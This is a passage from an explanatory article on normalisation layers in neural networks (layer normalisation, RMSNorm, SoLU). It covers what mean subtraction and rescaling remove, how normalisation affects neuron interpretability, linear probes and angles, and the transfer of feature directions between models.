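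In an early layer, an axis also can't capture the full concept it is labelled with. In the second layer, the images that most activated the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on a blue background, whether or not they were airplanes. Another problem is that the method requires uncorrelated, perpendicular axes, but real concepts often occur together, as airplanes and sky do. If the whitened averages for two concepts are (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are 37 degrees apart, the best perpendicular axes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each 27 degrees away from the concept it is supposed to represent. Chen and colleagues suggest giving groups of related concepts a shared set of axes instead.

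### Layer normalisation after the neurons

In a transformer, the neurons that researchers usually try to interpret are in the hidden layer of the feed-forward network (MLP). A learned linear map separates these neurons from the normalisation layer before them, so normalisation does not act on them directly. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studied an unusual case in which normalisation does act on them directly.

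They wanted to reduce the number of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues designed an activation function, SoLU, to discourage this:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

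Softmax turns the vector into positive weights that add up to 1, with the largest weights on the largest entries. SoLU therefore leaves a feature with its own neuron almost unchanged but shrinks a feature spread over several neurons. On its own, SoLU made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. With a layer normalisation added after SoLU, models of every size tested, up to 50 billion parameters, performed as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size.

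Part of the reason, they concluded, is that layer normalisation lets the spread-out features back in. An example with four neurons shows how:

| Input | After SoLU | Length | After layer normalisation | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.79 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | 0.52 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 |

After SoLU, the vector for the spread-out feature is a seventh as long as the vector for the feature with its own neuron. Layer normalisation makes them equally long, so the next layer receives both at full strength. A researcher who reads the neurons before the normalisation, as Elhage and colleagues did, could easily overlook the spread-out feature.

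They also point out that the softmax denominator has no effect on the model's output, because it divides all the neurons for one token by the same number, and layer normalisation cancels any such factor. But the denominator differs between tokens, so it does change the activations a researcher measures and which tokens rank among a neuron's strongest. It favours tokens for which few other neurons are active.

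Three of the paper's authors judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at text snippets on which it fired strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons were marked interpretable. With 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%.

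Another model, with 16 layers, had the extra layer normalisation but not SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the other two, so layer normalisation after the neurons may by itself make them easier to interpret. However, with 60 neurons per model, each percentage has a standard error of about 6 points, so the result is hard to distinguish from either no benefit or the full benefit of SoLU.

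Elhage and colleagues looked for the hidden features by comparing activations before and after normalisation. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Among weak activations, examples unrelated to these words were much more common after normalisation than before. The sorting was informal and not blind, but the pattern is what one would expect if layer normalisation amplified small, spread-out features. Elhage and colleagues have since also become more pessimistic about the readability test, because a neuron's strongest activations turned out to be a poor guide to its weaker ones.

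### Coordinates of the residual stream

In trained transformers, some coordinates of the residual stream stand out. This is unexpected because, apart from normalisation, only linear maps read from the stream and write to it, and these could absorb any rotation, so its coordinates should be no more meaningful than random directions. Layer normalisation could in principle be responsible, since its learned gains act on each coordinate separately and its mean subtraction singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal.

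Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this explanation and ruled it out, along with the limited precision of computer arithmetic. They tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the algorithm that most language models use for training. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of that parameter's typical gradient size, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinate axes.

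Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam gives a training result that depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two parameters is (3, 1). Gradient descent moves in the direction (3, 1). Adam's first step has about the same size for every parameter, so it moves in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the parameters by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). If we then take a step and rotate back, gradient descent has again moved in the direction (3, 1), but Adam has moved in the direction (1, 0).

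A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, makes the same argument for whole networks. Rotating the parameters, training with gradient descent and then reversing the rotation gives the same model as training without the rotation, whereas doing this with Adam gives a different model. Caples explains in a comment that gradient descent neither favours nor avoids aligning features with the coordinate axes, but a random start is very unlikely to align with them because there are so many possible directions. Caples guesses that alignment produced by Adam would persist if training switched to gradient descent.

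### Recent claims that most neurons are readable

Several results from 2026 suggest that neurons in language models are easier to interpret than researchers had believed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the directions learned by sparse autoencoders. They used this to trace circuits, the chains of components behind a particular behaviour, directly through neurons.

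In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a similar audit of the older GPT-2 XL, in which about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. In 2023, Cammarata had been able to interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. IBTimes UK notes that Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen3-32B audit preliminary.

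GPT-2 XL uses layer normalisation and Qwen3-32B uses RMSNorm, so if these estimates are right, normalising the residual stream does not prevent most neurons from having one main meaning. But the estimates do not measure the effect of normalisation, so neurons might be even easier to interpret in a model trained without it.

Cammarata also reinterprets a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He argues that it detects pointed, V-shaped contours, because it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes suppress it. Whether or not he is right, batch normalisation did not cause the neuron's apparent mixture of concepts, because the original InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation.

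How much the new percentages matter depends on what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, adds that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is based on figures that are not comparable. Nanda also doubts that researchers can be sure they have found everything a neuron does. The SoLU experiments support his doubt, because the features researchers missed there were in the weak activations, which layer normalisation then amplified.

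## What layer normalisation removes by subtracting the mean

When layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean from each coordinate, it removes only the vector's component along the uniform direction, (1, 1, ..., 1). RMSNorm skips this step. How much useful information the subtraction loses depends on what networks would otherwise store in that direction.

### Standardisation as geometry

Write $\hat u=(1,\dots,1)/\sqrt d$ for the uniform direction scaled to length 1. Subtracting the mean $\mu$ from every coordinate of an activation vector $x$ gives

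$$x-\mu\,(1,\dots,1)=x-(x\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u=x_\perp$$

which is the part of $x$ perpendicular to $\hat u$. The standard deviation is the length of this part divided by $\sqrt d$, so the standardised vector is

$$\frac{x-\mu\,(1,\dots,1)}{\sigma}=\sqrt d\;\frac{x_\perp}{\|x_\perp\|}$$

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes this as three steps: removing the component along the uniform direction, scaling the rest to length 1, and multiplying by $\sqrt d$. Input A in the example table, (2, 1, 3), splits into (2, 2, 2) and (0, −1, 1). Scaling the second part to length $\sqrt3$ gives (0, −1.22, 1.22), as before.

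Layer normalisation removes two numbers from each vector, its mean and the length of what remains after the mean is subtracted. The outputs are all perpendicular to $\hat u$ and have length $\sqrt d$, so they lie on a sphere of dimension $d-2$. This sphere is a circle when the vectors have three coordinates, and the two points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) when they have two. In the two-coordinate case, the output preserves only which coordinate was larger. RMSNorm removes the vector's length but does not subtract the mean, so its outputs lie on a sphere of dimension $d-1$.

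Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, work out which inputs layer normalisation makes identical. It maps any plane containing the uniform direction $\hat u$ to two opposite points, one for each side of the line along $\hat u$. Inputs A, B and C lie on the same side of the line in one such plane, so they have the same output. The vector (2, 3, 1) lies on the other side of the line in that plane, so it becomes the opposite point, (0, 1.22, −1.22).

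Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, shows that the constant $\epsilon$ makes the outputs slightly shorter than $\sqrt d$, noticeably so only when $x_\perp$ is very short. The learned gains then stretch the sphere along the neuron axes, and the learned bias shifts it. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the outputs of both layer normalisation and RMSNorm lie on ellipsoids. For layer normalisation, the outputs fill only the slice where a plane cuts through the ellipsoid.

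### What the gain and bias cannot restore

Gupta and colleagues explain the contrast with batch normalisation by comparing the number of statistics each method removes with the number of parameters it learns. Batch normalisation removes $d$ means and $d$ standard deviations, which its $d$ biases and $d$ gains can restore. Layer normalisation removes a mean and a standard deviation from every token. For a million tokens, that is two million numbers, while a layer with 4,096 coordinates has only 8,192 learned parameters to restore them.

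The example table already gave a more direct proof, since nothing can separate A and C once they have the same output.

A network can still keep the information it needs by not storing it in the mean. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses this trick to extend its proofs about transformers' computational power to models with layer normalisation. Its original construction stores the values 0, 1 and −1 in single coordinates. The modified one uses four coordinates for each value, encoding 0 as (1, −1, 1, −1), 1 as (1, 1, −1, −1), and −1 as (−1, −1, 1, 1). Every vector then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so layer normalisation leaves it unchanged. The proof uses four times the width for convenience, but a network has to give up only one of its $d$ directions to protect information from the mean subtraction alone.

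### Correlations that the subtraction adds and removes

Mean subtraction can create correlations between features that had none. Suppose the $d$ coordinates are independent and identically distributed. By symmetry, after layer normalisation they all have the same variance $v$, and every pair has the same covariance $c$. Because the coordinates of each output add up to zero, the variance of their sum is also zero:

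$$d\,v+d(d-1)\,c=0\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{c}{v}=-\frac{1}{d-1}$$

With four coordinates, every pair now has a correlation of −0.33, because when one coordinate is above the mean, the others must on average be below it. With 4,096 coordinates, the correlation is a negligible −0.0002.

Subtracting the mean does decorrelate the coordinates when the same signal is added to all of them. Suppose each coordinate is the sum of this signal and an independent part with the same variance, so that every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The subtraction cancels the signal, and the correlation becomes $-1/(d-1)$, which is almost zero in a wide layer. But if the signal raises half of the coordinates and lowers the other half by the same amount, it averages to zero across the coordinates, and the subtraction doesn't affect it. Mean subtraction therefore removes correlation only to the extent that a network's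 coordinates rise and fall together.

### How large the mean is in trained models

To measure how much there is to subtract, Gupta and colleagues passed one million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models and recorded the vectors before and after each normalisation layer. Five of the models use layer normalisation (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, GPT-Neo and two sizes of Pythia) and two use RMSNorm (Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B). In all the models except GPT-2 XL, the vectors entering the normalisation layers were already at about 90 degrees to the uniform direction, with very little spread, so subtracting the mean would remove little from them.

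In an earlier version with the same title, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) concluded only that the subtraction is redundant at inference. For the 2026 version, they also trained GPT-2-style models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, using either layer normalisation or RMSNorm under otherwise identical conditions, and measured the angles at checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the average angle was 90 degrees at every checkpoint with both methods, and angles to two randomly chosen vectors looked similar. They conclude that mean subtraction is unnecessary in training as well as at inference, and recommend RMSNorm.

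The measurements show that subtracting the mean changes most vectors very little. They are weaker evidence that the uniform direction contains no information, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost every direction is at about 90 degrees to a given vector. For example, a vector of 4,096 coordinates with a root mean square of 1 has a length of 64, so the axis of a neuron with a typical activation of 1 is at 89.1 degrees to it. By this measure, nearly every neuron would look redundant too. If half of the tokens were at 89 degrees to the uniform direction and half at 91, the average would be 90 degrees and the spread would be about what chance produces, but a linear probe could separate the two groups perfectly.

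Variance is a more sensitive measure. In *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) looked for the direction in which a model's vectors vary least. In the residual stream of Pythia language models, before the final normalisation, this direction nearly coincided with the uniform one (a cosine of at least 0.955). So the uniform direction in these models differs from a random one, even though the vectors are at about 90 degrees to both. In image models that use layer normalisation and were trained without labels, the cosine was only 0.01 to 0.06. Shirodkar and Narayanan attribute the difference to the training objective, but the models also differ in their data.

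Layer normalisation may be part of the reason language models leave this direction almost empty. Adding a constant to every coordinate of the stream doesn't change the output of any layer normalisation that reads it. In a pre-norm transformer, writing something useful along the uniform direction therefore doesn't lower the training loss, and neither does removing what happens to be there. This would also explain how GPT-2 XL can work well with a substantial mean in its stream. The near-right angles in models with layer normalisation can't show that these models would leave the direction unused if they were able to use it.

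RMSNorm models could use the uniform component, so they provide a fairer test. One could delete that component from every vector in a trained RMSNorm model and compare the damage with the damage from deleting other single directions. Gupta and colleagues measured only angles. Zhang and Sennrich's models performed about as well when trained without mean subtraction, which is better evidence that networks can do without it.

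In pre-norm transformers, RMSNorm can also replace layer normalisation exactly. Brody and colleagues point out that mean subtraction is a linear map, so an earlier linear layer can perform it. If an engineer subtracts the mean in advance from the token embeddings and from everything the sublayers write to the residual stream, every vector in the stream has mean zero. For such vectors, layer normalisation and RMSNorm do the same thing, apart from a learned bias that the next linear layer can supply. Shirodkar and Narayanan note that SliceGPT, a method for compressing language models, uses this rewrite.

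Every pre-norm model with layer normalisation therefore has an equivalent with RMSNorm, so mean subtraction doesn't let these models compute anything new. It can still affect how they train. *Bug or Feature$^2$*, for example, argues that subtracting the mean suppresses a drift in the weights.

### A direction with zero variance

The learned gains tilt the plane in which the outputs lie. Let $z$ be the standardised vector and $y_j=\gamma_jz_j+\beta_j$ the layer's output. If no gain is zero, dividing each output coordinate by its gain and adding up the results gives

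$$\sum_j\frac{y_j}{\gamma_j}=\sum_j z_j+\sum_j\frac{\beta_j}{\gamma_j}=\sum_j\frac{\beta_j}{\gamma_j}$$

because the $z_j$ add up to zero. The right-hand side is the same for every input. The outputs therefore have exactly zero variance along the inverse-gain direction, $(1/\gamma_1,\dots,1/\gamma_d)$, whatever the inputs are. With gains of 1, 2 and 4 and no bias, the example outputs for A and D become (0, −2.45, 4.90) and (1.22, 0, −4.90), and both are perpendicular to (1, 0.5, 0.25). If some gains are zero, Riechers shows, the zero-variance directions are instead the axes of those coordinates.

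If RMSNorm's inputs are independent standard normal numbers, its output coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances $\gamma_j^2$. Unlike layer normalisation's outputs, they therefore vary in every direction unless a gain is zero.

Shirodkar and Narayanan checked both results on nine models with layer normalisation and five with RMSNorm. They computed the direction of least variance after each model's final normalisation and compared it with the inverse-gain direction, which they read from the model's parameters. The table gives the absolute cosine between the two directions for six of the models.

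| Model | Normalisation | Cosine with inverse-gain direction | Cosine with uniform direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (text) | Layer normalisation | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-1B (text) | Layer normalisation | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| DINOv2-base (images) | Layer normalisation | 1.000 | 0.536 |
| ViT-B/16 (images) | Layer normalisation | 1.000 | 0.007 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (text) | RMSNorm | 0.029 | 0.013 |
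| Gemma4-31B (text) | RMSNorm | 0.097 | 0.013 |

The cosine with the inverse-gain direction was at least 0.9999 in all nine models with layer normalisation and at most 0.10 in the five with RMSNorm. Since the result is a theorem, the nine matches mainly confirm that the measurements are accurate. Shirodkar and Narayanan recommend using the comparison to check measurement code.

The last column shows that the gains in Pythia are similar enough for the uniform direction to be a good approximation of the zero-variance direction. In ViT-B/16 the two directions are almost perpendicular, so the model's normalised outputs do vary along (1, 1, ..., 1). The angle between the two directions can also grow during training. In Pythia-1B, the cosine between the least-variance direction and the uniform direction fell from 1.000 after the first training step to 0.991 at the end.

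The learned bias can add a constant along the inverse-gain direction, so the output there can be nonzero even though its variance is zero. In ViT-B/16 this constant was so large that an analysis that did not first subtract the average output gave a cosine of 0.54 with the inverse-gain direction instead of 1.000. The paper also claims that training creates directions about 1,000 times "deeper" than this one. That comparison uses average squared values, which include the constant from the bias, so it does not show that other directions vary less, which would be impossible because variance cannot be below zero.

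*Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) sets out the theory behind these tests. A dead direction is a direction in the space of a network's weights along which the sensitivity of the model's predictions to the weights falls to zero as the weights approach an exact solution. Shirodkar distinguishes the zero-variance direction of layer normalisation from the theory's results on how fast this sensitivity falls, because the zero variance is an exact identity that follows from the layer's arithmetic alone.

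A linear probe trained on layer-normalised vectors can have any weight along the zero-variance (inverse-gain) direction, because that weight only adds a constant to the output, which the probe's offset can cancel. Two probes can therefore point in different directions and still give identical outputs, which matters when researchers compare them. Penalising large weights during training removes this ambiguity, as does projecting out the zero-variance direction before the comparison.

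### Idle weights in the next layer

The same ambiguity affects the network's weights. Suppose a linear layer with $m$ outputs takes standardised vectors as input. Each output has its own row of $d$ weights, and adding the same number to every weight in a row does not change that output, because the input coordinates add up to zero. Therefore, $m$ of the layer's $md$ degrees of freedom have no effect on its outputs.

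Chun (2026) expresses this in *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* using the local learning coefficient, a measure of a model's effective complexity that equals half the number of parameters in the simplest case. Chun proves that, for a single linear layer trained with squared error, standardisation by layer normalisation lowers the coefficient by exactly $m/2$. RMSNorm doesn't lower it, because its outputs lie on a sphere that extends into all $d$ dimensions.

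The experiments used single layers with no more than 18 inputs and 10 outputs, trained to reproduce the outputs of a second, fixed layer. With four outputs, the estimated drop for layer normalisation was about 2.0, as predicted, whether the layer had 6, 10, 14 or 18 inputs. For RMSNorm, it was about zero throughout. With ten outputs, the estimate for layer normalisation was 3.68 instead of the predicted 5.0 and varied widely between runs, which Chun attributes to a failure of the estimation method.

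In large models the effect is relatively tiny, at one weight in 4,096 for a layer with 4,096 inputs. Chun conjectures that it also applies to each normalised layer of a deep network but tests only single layers.

The theorem also leaves out the learned bias, which can shift the vectors so that their coordinates no longer add up to zero. Weights that otherwise have no effect can then produce a constant output, and they become redundant again only if the next layer has its own bias. Chun tested a similar case with inputs whose coordinates add up to 1. For a layer without a bias, the estimated coefficient was 0.24 higher than with unconstrained inputs, although the theory predicts no difference. For a layer with a bias, it was 2.26 lower, close to the predicted drop of 2.

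### A possible use in attention

Brody and colleagues argue that mean subtraction can help a transformer by making it easy for an attention layer to weight all tokens equally. An attention layer bases each token's weight on a score, the inner product of a query vector with that token's key vector. Their analysis omits the learned gain and bias and uses the standardised vectors as keys. These are all perpendicular to the uniform direction, so a query along that direction gives every token a score of 0 and therefore the same weight. With the example's RMSNorm outputs as keys, the query (1, 1, 1) would give A a score of 2.78 and D a score of 2.32, so A would get more weight.

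The layer's learned parameters don't prevent this. Since all outputs have the same component along the inverse-gain direction, a query in that direction still gives every token the same score.

To test the idea, Brody and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with eight coordinates and a single attention head to find the most common token in a sequence of 50. Attending equally to every token solves this task, because averaging the tokens amounts to counting them. They trained ten models with mean subtraction and ten without. The models with mean subtraction learned queries close to the uniform direction. The other ten also solved the task, but needed three times as many training steps.

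Subtracting the mean makes it easier for a model to learn to attend equally to all tokens, but it isn't necessary, since a query of zero also gives every token the same score. Brody and colleagues report that the benefit is less evident in larger models, and suggest that training can find other solutions when there are more coordinates. They also find that the rescaling step helps in a different way, by letting any token receive the most attention. Large models that use RMSNorm work well, which fits the view that subtracting the mean matters little for attention at that size.

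### Whether this counts as de-biasing

Researchers who want to "de-bias" representations usually mean to remove the average activation vector, which all inputs share. Layer normalisation removes only the part of that vector along the uniform direction.

In the example table, the average activation vector is (5, 3, 4), the sum of a uniform part, (4, 4, 4), and a remainder, (1, −1, 0). Subtracting each row's mean removes the uniform part, which makes up 96% of the squared length. A uniform part this large is plausible directly after ReLU, where no coordinate is negative. The subtraction has a big effect there, and it is what made inputs less similar in the random networks of Joudaki and colleagues. But in the residual streams that Gupta and colleagues measured, most vectors had almost no uniform part to remove.

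A language model's vectors can therefore share a large offset in some other direction, and subtracting the mean will not remove it. The layer's learned bias can also add a new offset. To remove the shared offset, a researcher has to estimate the average activation vector from data and subtract it, whether the model uses layer normalisation or RMSNorm.

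## What is lost when vectors are rescaled, and what happens to directions and angles

Layer normalisation and RMSNorm produce the same output for a vector and its double, as inputs A and B in the example table show. If a vector's length encoded how strongly a property was present, the next layer would not receive that information.

How much a network loses in this way depends on what else its vectors contain.

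### Strength relative to the rest of the vector

Suppose a network represents a property along the direction $f=(1,-1,0,0)$. On their own, $f$ and $2f$ both normalise to (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0). Now suppose that every vector also contains a fixed component $b=(0,0,1,-1)$. Then $f+b$ is (1, −1, 1, −1), which normalisation leaves as it is, while $2f+b$ becomes (1.26, −1.26, 0.63, −0.63). The difference in strength survives. All these vectors have mean zero, so layer normalisation and RMSNorm give the same results. For a property of strength $s$ and a fixed component of size $k$,

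$$\mathrm{Norm}(sf+kb)=\sqrt2\;\frac{sf+kb}{\sqrt{s^2+k^2}}$$

The table shows the first coordinate of the output.

| Strength $s$ | $sf$ alone | $sf+b$ | $sf+10b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.26 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 0.53 |

When the fixed component $k$ is small, the first coordinate rises with the strength $s$ but soon levels off. When $k$ is large, the coordinate is almost proportional to $s$. It is also much smaller, but larger weights in the next layer can make up for that. In both cases, the first coordinate divided by the third is exactly $s/k$. Rescaling removes only the scale that all parts of a vector share, so a network loses the strength of a property only if everything else in the vector grows in proportion to it. To prevent this, the network has to reserve one direction for a fixed component.

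The residual stream of a pre-norm transformer also keeps its length, because normalisation rescales only the copy that each sublayer receives. A difference in length can therefore become a difference in direction. Suppose the stream contains $f$ at one token and $2f$ at another. A feed-forward sublayer receives the same input for both and adds the same output $b$ to both. The stream now contains $f+b$ and $2f+b$, which generally point in different directions, so the next sublayer receives different inputs. This cannot happen under post-norm, because normalisation rescales the stream itself.

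The length of a stream vector also affects how far an update turns it. An update of length 5, at right angles to the stream vector, turns a vector of length 20 by 14 degrees and one of length 40 by only 7 degrees.

### Rescaling as a non-linear function

RMSNorm, gains aside, leaves a vector's direction alone, which makes it sound almost like a linear operation. But its divisor depends on the vector, and in combination with linear layers it can compute non-linear functions. Let $s$ be a temperature, from −4 for very cold to 4 for very hot, and take $sf+b$ again:

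| Temperature $s$ | First coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −1.37 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 0.34 |

The first coordinate is a smooth version of the sign of $s$. The third separates extreme temperatures from ordinary ones, much as an absolute value would, and no linear function of $s$ can do that.

Points on a circle show the same two effects. If a linear layer stretches the horizontal axis by a factor of five before the rescaling, a point with horizontal position 0.5 moves to 0.94, and most points crowd toward the left and right ends. If the layer instead shifts the circle two units to the right, rescaling folds it. The opposite points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both land at (1, 0), while (0, 1) moves to (0.89, 0.45). By repeating such stretches and folds, a small network of linear layers three units wide, with rescaling as its only non-linearity, can learn to separate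 two interleaved spirals.

These examples show that a flat boundary in the residual stream, such as the one a linear probe draws, may not be flat after normalisation. They demonstrate what rescaling can compute, but don't establish what large language models use it for.

### A feature direction after normalisation

A linear probe or a sparse autoencoder assumes that a property has the same direction in every context. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, prove that layer normalisation preserves this arrangement. They write the activation vector in context $c$ as

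$$h(c)=\alpha(c)\,d_f+\eta(c)$$

where $d_f$ is the fixed direction of the feature, $\alpha(c)$ is its strength in that context, and $\eta(c)$ is everything else. Write $P$ for mean subtraction, $\sigma(h(c))$ for the vector's standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for the learned gains and bias. The layer's output is then

$$\mathrm{LN}(h(c))=\frac{\alpha(c)}{\sigma(h(c))}\,(\gamma\odot Pd_f)+\frac{\gamma\odot P\eta(c)}{\sigma(h(c))}+\beta$$

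where $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The new direction, $\gamma\odot Pd_f$, depends only on the old direction and the gains, so it too is the same in every context.

The proposition has three limits. It fails for a feature along the uniform direction, because mean subtraction deletes it.

The gains also rotate different directions differently, so the angles between them can change. With gains of 2, 1, 1 and 1, $f$ becomes (2, −1, 0, 0), a rotation of 18 degrees. A second feature $g=(1,1,-1,-1)$, originally at right angles to $f$, becomes (2, 1, −1, −1), and the angle between the two shrinks to 60 degrees. A probe along the new direction of $f$ therefore also gives a nonzero output for $g$. Saurez and colleagues state that such a probe recovers a signal proportional to the feature's strength, but this is true only if the rest of the vector stays perpendicular to the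 feature. In this example, the probe that works has the old probe's weights divided by the gains, (0.5, −1, 0, 0), and gives 0 for $g$. A probe trained on normalised vectors can learn these weights, but a researcher who found a direction in the stream and wants to use it after normalisation has to divide it by the gains.

Finally, the strength of the feature after normalisation depends on everything else in the vector, through $\sigma(h(c))$. The same amount of $f$ gives a first coordinate of 1.00 in $f+b$ and 0.45 in $f+3b$. Since $\sigma$ is always positive, the sign of the reading cannot change, so a probe that only tests whether a value is above zero gives the same result. A probe with any other threshold $\tau$ in the stream would need a threshold of $\tau/\sigma(h(c))$ after normalisation, which differs from token to token.

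The proposition applies to features that already have a direction, but a network can represent a property without giving it one. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on modular division, with a small non-linear network in place of the usual linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, while a linear probe on the same activation vectors reached about 20%. In some other runs, the model learned a linear solution and the probe also succeeded. They conclude that features must have directions if the output layer is linear, and may still have them if it is non-linear.

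### Which angles are well defined

With equal gains, RMSNorm preserves the angle between any two inputs, though not the distance, which afterwards depends on the angle alone.

It is less obvious whether angles in the residual stream mean anything. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) calculates, for thousands of words, the direction at a chosen layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce the word at that position or later in the text. Its method, the Jacobian lens, averages the model's linear response over many contexts. Words with related effects have similar directions, so the angles between directions reflect how closely the words' effects are related.

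In a network without normalisation, those angles would be arbitrary, because they could change without affecting the model's output. Suppose two words have the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. An engineer could double all the weights that write to the first coordinate of the stream and halve all the weights that read from it. The output would stay the same, but the two directions would become (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1), which are 63 degrees apart.

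RMSNorm rules out such rewrites. Write $n(h)=\sqrt d\,h/\|h\|$ for RMSNorm with its gains moved into the next linear layer, and suppose an engineer replaces every stream vector $h$ with $Mh$, where $M$ is an invertible matrix. The next layer can compensate only if there is a matrix $T$ such that $n(Mh)=T\,n(h)$ for every non-zero $h$. Murphy and Brostow prove that this requires $M$ to be a rotation or reflection combined with a uniform change of scale:

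1. Written out, the condition is $Mh/\|Mh\|=Th/\|h\|$.
2. Multiplying both sides by $\|h\|\,M^{-1}$ gives $M^{-1}T\,h=\frac{\|h\|}{\|Mh\|}\,h$. The matrix $M^{-1}T$ therefore turns every vector into a multiple of itself.
3. The multiple must be the same for all vectors. If it were 1 for $h_1$ and 2 for $h_2$, the matrix would send $h_1+h_2$ to $h_1+2h_2$, which is not a multiple of $h_1+h_2$.
4. So $\|Mh\|$ is the same multiple of $\|h\|$ for every $h$, and a linear map with this property preserves all angles.

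Doubling the first coordinate fails this test. It leaves the directions of (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged, so $T$ would have to be the identity. But the doubling also maps (1, 1) to (2, 1), which points in a different direction.

Layer normalisation also allows a rewrite that adds any amount of the uniform direction to the stream, because the layer subtracts it again. This doesn't affect the word directions, which are all perpendicular to the uniform direction, but it can change the angles between activation vectors. Researchers should therefore subtract each vector's mean before comparing angles in such a model.

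The proof covers linear changes of basis within one network. Two networks with unrelated weights could still compute the same function with different angles between their vectors.

Batch normalisation, which can be folded into the neighbouring convolution at inference, places no such restriction on the basis. Murphy and Brostow show that ReLU does restrict it in a residual network that applies ReLU after each addition. The only changes of basis allowed there are reordering the channels and multiplying each one by its own positive constant. Changing these constants changes the angles between vectors, so a cosine measured in such a network depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale for each channel, unless the researcher first puts the channels on a common scale.

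### Carrying directions from one model to another

If the angles between word directions are well defined, one can compare them across models. If two models have the same angles, a single rotation should map one model's word directions onto the other's. Murphy and Brostow fitted such rotations on some of the words that two models share. They then tested the rotations on words left out of the fit, by adding each rotated direction to the receiving model's activations and recording how its output changed.

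For pairs of language models from different families, the researchers fitted on 6,000 words and tested on 300. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they compared the side effects of a transferred direction with those of the receiving model's own direction. The other tests sent directions from language models into Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, into the image generator SDXL, and into image classifiers trained without text.

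| Transfer | Measure | Rotation | Best linear map | Receiver's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between language models, late layers | Correlation of side effects | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1 (by definition) |
| Language model to Qwen3-VL | New object named | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| Language model to SDXL | New object drawn | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Language model to image classifier | Increase in log-odds | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
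| Image classifier to language model | Increase in log-odds | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

Rotations fitted on shuffled words had almost no effect. When Qwen3-VL was shown a photograph of two dogs side by side, adding a rotated direction to one half made it report the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests. Directions also transfer between language models and image classifiers, but with only about a fifth of the effect of the receiving model's own direction.

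In most of these tests, a rotation does nearly as well as a map that can also stretch and shear. Between language models, most of the remaining gap comes from differences in scale along each model's axes. When Murphy and Brostow whitened each model's directions before fitting the rotation, the correlation rose from 0.72 to 0.77.

Normalisation makes the comparison legitimate, but it doesn't explain why the models agree. It makes angles well defined within each model, but those angles could still be completely different between models. To test its role, Murphy and Brostow trained a small image transformer twice with layer normalisation and twice with Dynamic Tanh, which instead squashes each coordinate separately and never computes a mean or a length. Relative to the best linear map, rotations did no worse with Dynamic Tanh. The ratio of the rotation's performance to the linear map's was 0.10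 higher in one direction of transfer and 0.03 higher in the other, which is within the margin of error.

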